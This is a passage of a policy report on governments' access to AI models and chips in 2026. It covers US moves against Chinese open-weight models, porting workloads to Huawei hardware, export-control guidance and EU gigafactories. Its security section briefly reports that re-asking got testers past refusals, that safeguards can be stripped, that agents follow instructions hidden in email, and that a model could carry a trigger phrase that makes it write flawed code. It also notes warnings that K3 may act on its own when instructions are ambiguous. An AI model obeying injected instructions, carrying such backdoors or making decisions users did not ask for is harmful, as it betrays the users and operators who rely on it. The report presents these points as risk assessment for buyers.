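K3's release revived a dispute inside the US government. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that officials had considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. They had also considered putting developers on the Entity List, which restricts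 exports to named companies.

American companies that use open models responded with two public statements. One was a letter that the Little Tech Association sent to the administration on 22 July on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the association asked for continued access to open models already available worldwide, with safeguards that depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how. It also cited a survey of start-ups from Y Combinator, an investor in young companies, in which nearly half of respondents ran most of their live services on open models.

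The second statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was dated 24 July and had wider support, with more than 270 companies and organisations signed on by 3 August. It argues that open models protect customers from lock-in, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It accepts that nobody can recall weights after release, but says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

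The statement never mentions China. It opposes "premature restrictions on open models", and a company could sign it while still wanting to keep Chinese models out. This may explain why OpenAI added its name, as Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development*. Google also signed, but Anthropic was not on the August list.

The two closed developers made a different case in Washington that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that once weights are public, the developer cannot revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI said it supported openness within a national framework, which it did not describe, and warned about distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was among those who suspected the leading companies wanted rules that would hold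 back their competitors.

A government wants a fallback model that can't be withdrawn once it is released, which is the feature Amodei objects to. His facts are not in dispute, and AISI also notes that open-weight release is irreversible.

Distillation gave Washington a reason to act against Chinese developers without opposing open models. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies allegedly obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026)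 notes that distillation is a legitimate and common technique, but reports that the agencies see this extraction as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

If the agencies are right, foreign users of Chinese open models depend indirectly on American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its defences in October, partly by stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. Such measures could slow the development of the next Kimi or Qwen model.

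Washington had not banned Chinese open models by early December 2026. CTB with Zhou Zhou found in October that Washington had not put any developer on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, and people could still freely download its newest model, so a listing alone seems to do little to stop people from getting published weights. AsiaOne reports that in November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea would go further.

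Congress has concentrated on promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. A bill it advanced in September would do both, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' November recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. Business groups are still lobbying against restrictions. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports an appeal from the Business Software Alliance on 2 December.

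A ban would probably affect other countries through American companies. A ministry that ran K3 on an American cloud could lose access to it, and Hugging Face, an American company, might have to remove the files. A ministry with its own copy and servers would be safer, unless Washington made future chip licences conditional on not using Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country's closed service and its fallback could then both depend on the same government.

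### Foreign control and weights hosted at home

The Little Tech Association proposed restricting only some uses of Chinese AI. Governments and operators of critical infrastructure could apply stricter rules to models that a company in an adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or operates remotely. Hosting or adapting public weights domestically would not trigger those rules unless the foreign company kept some control, remote access or ability to see the data.

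Under this proposal, a hospital that used K3 through Moonshot's API would face the stricter rules. It would be exempt from them if it ran K3 on its own servers, unless it gave Moonshot's engineers a login for maintenance. Inspectors could check most of this from contracts, accounts and network traffic, which is far easier than predicting how a model with 2.8 trillion parameters might behave.

Airbnb already defends its use of Qwen in similar terms. It told Reuters that its few Chinese models run only through approved US-based providers, with data and operations kept separate. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, replied more generally that risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. He is right, because the proposal addresses who operates a model and sees the data, but not behaviour that the developer trained into the weights.

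### Security and bias in the weights

The software used to run a model can send data to Beijing, although the weights file alone cannot. The risk is greater if the model acts as an agent with access to email, files and the internet. Moonshot warns in its release notes, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, that K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous. A ministry can limit the damage by giving the model only the permissions a task requires and blocking outside connections.

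Tests of Chinese models' safeguards have found them weak. In the joint assessment, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers usually got past the refusals by asking again. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also report that the attacker in a series of breaches at South Korean banks used a Chinese testing tool with a DeepSeek model.

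These findings are mostly about what criminals could do with a model. Declining to download K3 would not protect a government from those criminals, since they can download it anyway. A model that does not refuse to examine an attack can even be useful to a defender.

The risks to the user are different, and the best-known official tests of them are on older models. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task, such as a command hidden in an email. These results may not hold for K3, which comes from another company and a later generation, but they show that buyers need to test for both problems,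 in their own languages and on subjects Beijing cares about.

Retraining may remove some of the bias. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, runs a Qwen model on its own systems and says it "substantially retrained" the model for safety, accuracy and neutrality. The company's statement includes no test results, so it shows only that a cautious organisation thought the problem manageable.

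The House committees raise the harder problem that ordinary tests may miss some differences in a Chinese model's behaviour. A model might, for example, write flawed code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and no test could try every phrase. Any model trained by someone else carries this risk, whether American or Chinese, but a government has more reason to worry if it thinks the developer's home country might be an adversary. Such a government could reasonably use K3 to summarise public documents but keep it away from power grid controls.

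### American, European and other open models

A government that decides against Chinese weights can keep a copy of another open-weight model. American options include Meta's Muse Glimmer and older Llama models, Nvidia's Nemotron, Reflection AI's Beam and Google's Gemma. In Europe, France's Mistral publishes weights for some of its models, Switzerland has Apertus, and a British consortium planned to release a national model in late 2026. The UAE has the Falcon family.

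The House committees concluded that the United States has no open model that can compete with Chinese ones on both price and performance. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would not fix this. It compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices and reduced choice at home while Chinese makers advanced elsewhere.

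Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting security logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code do not need a frontier model. They estimate that adapting an open model to a national language or a priority field costs less than $10 million. Smaller models need fewer accelerators, so a ministry could afford to run one every day and find the model's faults before an emergency.

Once a government has downloaded an American open model, it is as hard to recall as a Chinese one. Washington's review of frontier models exempts open releases for now. Access to later American models would depend on Washington and on companies that may decide to stop publishing, as access to K3's successors depends on Beijing and Moonshot. Storage is cheap enough for a government to keep models from both countries. The same accelerators could run whichever model a ministry needed, if its engineers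 had already tested its applications with each one.

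## Open standards and mixed hardware: moving AI work between Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips

Storing models from several developers is cheap, but keeping accelerators from several makers ready to run the same model is harder. Nvidia (CUDA), AMD (ROCm) and Huawei (CANN) each have their own software for turning a model into instructions for their chips. Open-source software hides many of the differences, but moving a model between them still reduces speed and takes engineers' time, and with Huawei's chips it also brings a legal risk.

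### From a request down to the chip

Suppose an official asks a ministry's AI assistant to summarise a letter, and the assistant uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model. The assistant sends the letter to an inference server, a program that keeps the model in memory and shares it among many users. Many organisations use vLLM, an open-source inference server. It groups the letter with other people's requests and passes them to the model together.

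An AI model is a long series of mathematical operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Developers usually write it in PyTorch, an open-source library that began at Meta. The PyTorch code specifies which tables to multiply but not how a particular chip should do it. Each operation therefore needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on one kind of chip. Kernels come from the chipmaker's library, a compiler or engineers who write them by hand.

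An 8-bit version of this model takes up about 300 gigabytes, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026). That is slightly more than even Nvidia's B300 can hold, so several chips have to share the work and keep exchanging results. Each chipmaker supplies another library for this exchange: NCCL for Nvidia, RCCL for AMD and HCCL for Huawei.

| Layer | What carries over to another chip | What engineers have to redo or replace |
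|---|---|---|
| Application | Request format, connections to tools | Little, if the model stays the same |
| Inference server | Most of vLLM's scheduling and memory management | The plugin for each chip family |
| Model | PyTorch code and weights | Custom operations, some number formats |
| Kernels | Source code in a portable language such as Triton | Tuning, and anything written directly in CUDA |
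| Chipmaker's software | Almost nothing | CUDA, ROCm or CANN, and the drivers |
| Links between chips | Standard network equipment | The communication library and any proprietary links |

Triton, which OpenAI develops, lets programmers write kernels in a form of Python, and compilers translate the same code for different chips. ONNX, which Facebook and Microsoft introduced in 2017, is a file format that stores a whole model as its weights and a list of standard operations. Any chip with software for those operations can run the file. ONNX suits small models with established designs, such as image classifiers. It helps less with the largest language models, whose developers keep inventing operations that the standard does not yet include.

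### Kernels and number formats

The kernel that most affects a language model's speed is often the one for attention, the step in which the model compares each piece of text with earlier ones. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) compared several versions of this kernel on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250. PyTorch's generic version has 29 lines of code and runs on both chips, but it was 6 to 13 times slower than libraries that engineers had tuned by hand. The best-known library, FlashAttention, has almost 70,000 lines. Engineers had to rework over 40% of it to get full speed on the AMD chip, and adapting it to a new generation of Nvidia's own chips took them more than a year.

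Triton avoids much of this work. The three IBM researchers wrote an attention kernel of about 1,100 lines and let a program try different settings for up to 24 hours on each chip. The same source code then ran at 78% to 230% of the speed of the hand-tuned libraries. But the settings did not transfer between chips, and with the AMD chip's best settings, the Nvidia chip sometimes ran at only 7% of its proper speed.

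In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues later raised a Triton kernel's performance from 19.7% to 105.9% of the best available. vLLM has adopted their kernel as its default for attention on AMD chips. An organisation with both Nvidia and AMD chips can therefore use one open program for the hardest part of inference. Neither IBM study tested Huawei's chips.

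Chips also differ in the number formats they can process directly. Developers make a model smaller and faster by storing its numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. If a chip has no circuits for a format, its software has to convert the numbers first, which takes extra time, memory or both. Nvidia's H100 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers but not 4-bit ones. Huawei's Ascend 910 series supports neither, though it can use 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia, AMD and other companies published a common standard for small formats in 2023. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 supports standard formats as well as Huawei's own 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Converting a model can slightly change its answers, so engineers have to recheck its quality as well as its speed.

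### Links between chips

Chips in the same rack need very fast links because they read and write one another's memory. Nvidia uses its proprietary NVLink for this. AMD, Google, Microsoft and other companies support an open alternative, UALink. Its first full specification came out in April 2025 and allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a group. Ultra Ethernet adapts ordinary Ethernet to carry AI traffic between racks, and its first specification came out in June 2025. Huawei has published specifications for its own system, Lingqu.

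These standards let a buyer get switches and cables from several companies, and perhaps keep the network when it replaces the chips. They do not make it practical to train one model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, because the communication libraries and kernels still differ. A country that owned both would probably run them as separate groups. That works well for inference, because each request is independent and can go to either group, but less well for training, where all the chips work on the same model and the slowest hold up the rest.

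### Compatible interfaces for applications

Applications are the easiest part to move. Many suppliers and inference servers accept requests in OpenAI's API format, so a programmer can often change supplier by editing an address, a password and a model name. Yu served DeepSeek's model from Huawei chips through this kind of interface, so programs could send it requests without any code specific to the hardware.

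The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job for tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation a year later. For example, a ministry can write one MCP connection to its land registry and use it with any AI application that supports the protocol. Without a shared protocol, it might need a separate connection for each supplier.

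Even when formats are compatible, the ministry still has to test its applications after switching models, because the new model may call the wrong tool or fail to follow an instruction that the old one followed. Moving the same model to another chip avoids most of these problems, which is a good reason to pair a second chip supplier with open weights.

### Moving training to Huawei chips

In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a conversion tool to get training programs written for Nvidia's H100 running on Huawei's Ascend 910C. On four tasks, including training a small language model and an image classifier, the first working versions took on average 2.8 times as long as the Nvidia originals.

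The hardware accounted for only part of the gap. The 910C's lower peak speed alone would make training take about 1.3 times as long. Much of the rest came from PyTorch's compiler, which merges small operations into larger, faster ones. In one test, eight H100s took 128 seconds with the compiler on and 338 seconds with it off, while the first version for eight Ascend chips took 563 seconds. The compiler is open source, but it did not produce a complete working program on the Ascend chips.

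An AI agent then rewrote the slow parts. It examined what the compiler had changed in the Nvidia version and looked for similar optimisations for the Ascend chips. After at most eight hours of tuning per task, average training time fell from 2.8 to 1.5 times the Nvidia figure. The agent also worked on 27 versions of a heavily optimised language-model benchmark, for up to 18 hours each, and cut the average from 4.0 to 2.0 times the Nvidia figure.

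If those ratios held for large projects, a 100-day training run would take 150 to 200 days on a similar number of 910Cs. But Chen and colleagues used no more than eight chips at a time, and communication between chips takes up a larger share of the work in a cluster of thousands. Their times also exclude the tuning.

This method would be hard to use for the first time in an emergency. The agent needed the compiled Nvidia version as a guide, so engineers should do the work while they still have Nvidia chips. The agent also ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed American model that Washington could restrict in a dispute that also cut off the chips.

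Agents are also less reliable on chips that few people program. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing Triton kernels for six kinds of chip. One agent, AutoKernel, got 87% of 110 operations right on Nvidia but only 25% on chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese company. Agents built for writing kernels used about 5 million tokens for each correct kernel. That would cost roughly $7 at the study's average price, far less than an engineer's time. The study used models older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so success rates have probably risen since.

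### Moving inference to Huawei chips

Yu's field study describes one organisation's effort to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a version that can read images, on 16 Ascend 910 chips. The models would not start, or gave wrong results, until Yu applied 12 corrections to the source code of Huawei's vLLM plugin. Yu also had to switch off several features that would have made the system faster. Some faults appeared only when real requests arrived, after a start-up that looked normal. One fault silently corrupted the model's output.

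Under sustained load, errors inside the chips sometimes stopped the service. Yu added a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. For one of the two models, total output was highest with about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell with six or more. Once everything worked, the image model's test scores matched or exceeded those from the original software. Yu concludes that engineering costs more than the hardware, but does not count the hours or compare the speed with Nvidia's chips. The workloads were also deliberately demanding, so a simpler model might well have caused less trouble.

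DeepSeek has done much better on newer chips. On 1 December 2026 it published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a later model, on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the service was already handling substantial live traffic. Over two hours, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the length of a book.

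Caching explains much of that speed. When a user continues a conversation or asks again about the same document, the server can reuse earlier calculations. The server reused 97.2% of input tokens, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, so it had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each chip took in 929,600 tokens a second including the reused ones, but only 26,030 without them. A ministry that sent a different long document each time would benefit much less from caching.

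DeepSeek has not published equivalent figures for Nvidia chips, so outsiders cannot calculate what it lost by moving. But the service shows that an Ascend system can handle a large commercial workload, which Yu's 16 chips could not show. DeepSeek estimates that, at off-peak prices, each chip brings in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour in revenue, before costs.

Getting there took a great deal of specialised work. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) report that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software tools at the end of September, including tools for attention, matrix multiplication and communication between chips. They explain that Huawei needed a leading developer to prove its chips, while DeepSeek could not buy all the computing it needed. They call Huawei's software mature, which is hard to reconcile with Yu's experience in July. The newer chip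 accounts for part of the difference, but DeepSeek, unlike most ministries, also has engineers who know the model and can write their own kernels.

The code is free to use and modify, and it also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so one program can run DeepSeek's models on either Huawei or Nvidia hardware. Someone who wanted to run Llama or Mistral on Huawei's Ascend 950 could reuse parts of the code but would have to adapt and test the rest.

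### The US guidance on Huawei chips

Foreign customers have been able to rent the Ascend 950 through Huawei Cloud since 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei has few accelerators to spare, so the amount available to them may be small. Renting also leaves the customer dependent on a company that Beijing can direct, and Washington claims that using the chips may be illegal.

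On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. The Japan Times reports that the department later changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. China's commerce ministry replied that only the wording had changed, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

The ministry was largely right. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) addresses "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". BIS reasons that Huawei or its factories probably used American design software or chipmaking equipment, which would bring the chips under American law through the foreign direct product rule. Sending the designs to a factory, or the finished chips back to Huawei, therefore probably required an American licence, and doing so without one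 would have broken the rules.

General Prohibition 10, one of the basic rules of American export control, forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item if they know such a violation has occurred. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. By publishing its suspicions, BIS made it hard for anyone to claim ignorance. It had done the same in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had flown to Russia.

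Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that officials have told industry groups that updating software that supports an Ascend chip's use counts as servicing the chip under the guidance. He finds the legal basis for this broad reading unclear. If officials are right, an American company that maintained Ascend support in an open-source project could be taking a legal risk, so the guidance may discourage work on the shared software that makes mixing chips practical.

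BIS names three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but says the list is incomplete. The presumption covers any Chinese-designed chip above the control threshold. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 8,000. This is above the main threshold of 4,800, so the 950 appears to be covered too. BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to test its technical abilities, but not for a ministry that wants the chip as a backup.

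The guidance still appears to be in force. BIS is not known to have withdrawn it, and the agency's November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, on which the argument relies. BIS is also not known to have punished a foreign user of Ascend chips, and it does not explain in the guidance whether renting a chip in a Huawei data centre counts as "using" it. A buyer can escape the presumption by showing that Huawei and its factory had the necessary licences, but is unlikely to be able to do so.

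The possible penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, which would cut the offender off from American technology. Losing that access would matter little to an organisation with no American suppliers, but it could severely harm one that runs both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The guidance therefore most strongly deters buyers who want to use both. Malaysia's government disowned its Huawei project a week after BIS issued the guidance.

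### Two American vendors and one government

Nvidia and AMD chips are the easiest pair to combine. PyTorch and vLLM support both, the IBM work covers them too, and using them together raises no legal problem. A buyer with both can bargain over prices, and can keep working if one company has a long waiting list, a faulty product or financial trouble. This protection is incomplete because TSMC in Taiwan makes both companies' leading chips.

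An American licensing order would usually affect both Nvidia and AMD, because BIS controls accelerators by their technical capabilities, not by who designed them. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gives Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350X as examples of chips covered by the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned customers. The November rule also treats them alike.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule limits unlicensed computing for Chinese and other restricted customers to 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator could not avoid it by dividing the work between Nvidia and AMD chips. An operator also could not avoid the rule by buying the chips inside servers made in another country.

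A second American supplier helps when Washington targets one company, as it did in the 18-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models. BIS could send a similar letter to Nvidia alone, and AMD's customers would be unaffected. But if Washington wanted to deny accelerators to a particular country, it would have little reason to exempt AMD.

### Moving between clouds

Most customers rent accelerators, so changing chips may also mean changing cloud companies. Containers make it easier to change clouds by packaging a program with the software it needs. A container that works with Nvidia chips at Amazon will probably work with the same chips at Google, but it will not work with AMD or Huawei chips unless engineers replace the parts that depend on CUDA. Identity systems, databases and monitoring tools can be harder to move than the model, because each cloud has its own.

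The European Union has tried to lower these barriers by law. Its Data Act, whose switching rules began to apply on 12 September 2025, covers cloud companies that serve customers in the EU. A contract may not require more than two months' notice to leave. After that, the old supplier normally has 30 days to help the customer move while keeping the service running, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching, including data transfer.

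Moving a model usually costs more in rewriting and testing software than in transfer fees, and the customer still pays for that work. At $0.09 a gigabyte, a common list price, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes out of a cloud costs about $140, though large archives cost much more. A customer that uses two clouds at once may still have to pay for transfers, but the supplier can charge only what they cost it.

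A supplier's duties depend on what it sells. A supplier that rents out basic computing must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from a similar service elsewhere, but it need not rebuild the customer's system there. For more complete services, including most AI platforms, the supplier must provide open interfaces and let the customer export its data in a common format. It need not hand over its trade secrets. A company that has adapted a closed model through a supplier's API could therefore take its examples and records with it, but probably not the adapted model.

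The Data Act also cannot ensure that another cloud has spare accelerators, and it depends on the old supplier being free to help. A 30-day transition is useful when a customer is unhappy with the price or service, but a government order can take effect much faster. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order from Washington. To keep working after such an order, a customer needs a tested copy already running, or ready to run, somewhere else.

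### When a second supplier pays for itself

Keeping such a copy costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. A second supplier is worth having on financial grounds if

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the yearly chance of an interruption that the second supplier would survive, *L* is the loss it would avoid and *C* is its yearly cost. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the break-even chance. A backup that costs $1 million a year and would avoid a $20 million loss is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%.

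Suppose a ministry rents Nvidia chips from an American cloud company. Each year there is a 4% chance that the company fails to provide the service, because of a technical disaster or a contract dispute, and a 4% chance that Washington orders the service to stop. Either event would cost $20 million more without a backup than with one. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes, for simplicity, that the two events never happen in the same year.

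| Backup | Yearly cost | Chance of an interruption it would survive | Expected loss avoided each year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD chips at a second American cloud | $1.0 million | 4% | $0.8 million | –$0.2 million |
| American chips that the ministry owns and runs | $1.2 million | 8% | $1.6 million | +$0.4 million |
| Ascend chips rented from Huawei | $1.4 million | 8% | $1.6 million | +$0.2 million |

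An order from Washington would probably stop both American clouds, so the AMD backup helps only when the company running the first one fails. This makes the backup worth $800,000 a year, less than its $1 million cost. If the ministry treated the two clouds as independent, it would count the full 8% risk and overestimate the savings at $1.6 million a year. With these costs and losses, a second American cloud is worth paying for only if orders from Washington make up less than 37.5% of the total risk.

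Owning 64 accelerators would cost about $1.9–3.2 million by the earlier estimate, or $0.5–0.8 million a year over four years, which leaves some money for staff and electricity. These chips are American too, but they would keep working after an order from Washington until they wore out. In this example, the ministry benefits more from running the hardware itself than from choosing a different American brand.

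The Huawei option covers both risks, but it costs more because it requires extra engineering and may need more chips for the same work. The table leaves out the legal risk of using Ascend chips. With a 1% chance each year of a $20 million American penalty, the option would only break even. A ministry that depends heavily on American technology in other areas could lose far more than $20 million.

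Nobody can estimate the chance of an order from Washington with much confidence. The shutdown in June is the only case of its kind, and it involved models, not rented chips. The ministry can still work out how likely an order would have to be to justify each backup. With a 4% chance of company failure, the chips it owns are worthwhile if the yearly chance of an order is above 2%. The second American cloud would lose the ministry money however likely an order was.

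## Shared computing and guaranteed access: Europe's gigafactories and the proposals of middle powers

A ministry that cannot afford its own backup could share one with other countries, or ask the US government to promise in advance not to cut off its service. The European Union is trying sharing on a large scale, with plans for up to seven AI "gigafactories", each at least three times the size of Europe's most powerful public AI computer. India, Switzerland and a group of small states have tried cheaper kinds of sharing. No country has publicly obtained a firm promise of this kind from the US government.

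### A test for neutral supply

A neutral supply arrangement is a source of chips, computing or models that neither Washington nor Beijing could cut off alone. Hardly any arrangement is neutral at every layer, so the test has three parts:

- Who can stop new chips?
- Who can stop the service or its updates?
- Who can stop the next model?

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, a shared computer that was neutral only as a service would have given its users somewhere to run other models, but it would not protect them from a five-year chip embargo.

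The people who run a shared system can cut users off too, as happened with SWIFT. A Latvian ministry that used a computer in Finland would have to trust the Finnish government and the operator.

### EuroHPC and the planned gigafactories

The EU has pooled money for supercomputers since 2018 through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members govern it, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a presentation for bidders. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and small companies free support. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of the supercomputers, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

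A January 2026 regulation let EuroHPC add gigafactories, and EuroHPC invited bids on 30 July. Groups of companies will build and run the sites, and EuroHPC and national governments will buy computing time from them.

| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
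| EU money per site at opening | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The minimum sizes come from EuroHPC's preliminary June presentation, but the July call kept similar proportions. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) gives a minimum of 100,000 chips for every site, although the presentation set that figure only for the three large ones. EuroHPC adjusts chip counts for performance, so a bidder could reach 100,000 H100 equivalents with about 40,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

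At their minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have the computing power of 600,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has nearly twice that. Qatar could import more computing power than the seven sites combined if it used its whole American allowance on B300s. The sites may be larger than the minimum, since bidders score better for offering more chips.

### Money and sites by December 2026

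The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, a programme through which the EU hopes to attract €200 billion in investment. They account for about €30 billion of that target: €20 billion from private investors, €5 billion from the EU and €5 billion from national governments.

Only €1 billion of the EU's share comes from its current budget, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical analysis by the European digital policy group Open Future. The other €4 billion depends on the EU adopting its next long-term budget. Secured EU money therefore covers about 3% of the gigafactories' planned cost and 0.5% of InvestAI's target.

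Governments promise to spend this public money on computing time once a site works. None of it pays for construction, so the companies have to finance the site until then. Open Future reports that the EU's purchases may equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and that participating states must at least match them. A large site would therefore need about €5.9 billion of equipment to qualify for the full €1 billion of EU money. This arrangement protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but it favours bidders who can borrow billions.

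EuroHPC set a deadline of 12 November, and the Commission moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived. This is weak evidence about companies' interest, since they have no reason to submit a complicated bid three weeks early. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the December deadline for large sites.

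EuroHPC had not announced any winning sites by early December, but several groups had announced plans. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to spread a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026). Portugal is backing a site at the port of Sines. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts the public money for computing time there at up to €200 million, which EuroHPC would match. Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so the medium sites may not open until late 2028.

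### How neutral the gigafactories would be

Washington could still block exports of new chips to the gigafactories. Under the EU's terms, bidders may buy hardware from Europe or "likeminded countries", which presumably rules out Huawei. EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider European chips, especially for the expansion, but does not require them to use any. The Commission has signed letters of intent on hardware supply with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), an information page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. All three companies are American and cannot guarantee that the US government will grant export licences.

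American rules would also affect whom the sites could serve. EuroHPC wants their infrastructure to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences", but the US chip rule of November 2026 would still limit their unlicensed work for Chinese-owned companies to the equivalent of about 760 H100s, less than 1% of a large gigafactory. Europe may not want Chinese business above that limit anyway.

The service itself would be much better protected. An organisation that Europeans own and control must lead each group of companies, and the sites and their core data must stay under EU law. Subcontractors must not be subject to foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them. If EuroHPC enforces these terms, an order from Washington to an American cloud company could not shut down a whole gigafactory.

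It could shut down part of one, however. Open Future notes that American cloud companies may be "anchor customers", which rent large amounts of capacity and help cover a site's costs. They may run their own services there without being subject to the sovereignty conditions. A European hospital that used Microsoft's cloud inside a gigafactory could therefore lose its service, just as it could today. The European owners would still have the chips and could rent them to someone else, which is better than if Microsoft owned the data centre.

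The programme pays for computing but does not include a model, so the supply of the next model would depend on who rents the sites. A large gigafactory could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules, in about a month. Europe would have enough hardware to train a powerful model, but it would need a developer with the money and researchers to do it.

The Commission is also promoting a Cloud and AI Development Act, which it expects to help triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The extra capacity would not necessarily be under European control. The Commission's own impact assessment, which Open Future cites, found that data-centre companies often lease new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment faster. Two older efforts focus on control. Gaia-X tries to link European cloud providers through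 common rules, and EuroStack promotes European storage and cloud services. They could make it harder for Washington to stop a service, but they do not provide a European alternative to Nvidia's chips.

A gigafactory would add another gatekeeper for governments outside Europe. EuroHPC planned in June to admit users from like-minded countries and require its own approval for high-risk ones. A country could count as like-minded by belonging to the OECD or signing one of several agreements, including Pax Silica. Kazakhstan would apparently qualify that way.

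### India, Switzerland and the small states

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a supercomputer set up in India in 2026 as an example of a workable compromise. The UAE financed it, and its chips are American. The money helps India, but the UAE has made its own promises to Washington about China, so it would be an unlikely partner if India ever wanted to replace the American chips with Huawei's.

A shared computer also solves only part of India's problem. Singh and Sengupta find that India has made progress on data and computing but has less control over models. It lacks a coordinated way to update models, correct their biases and check their behaviour after launch.

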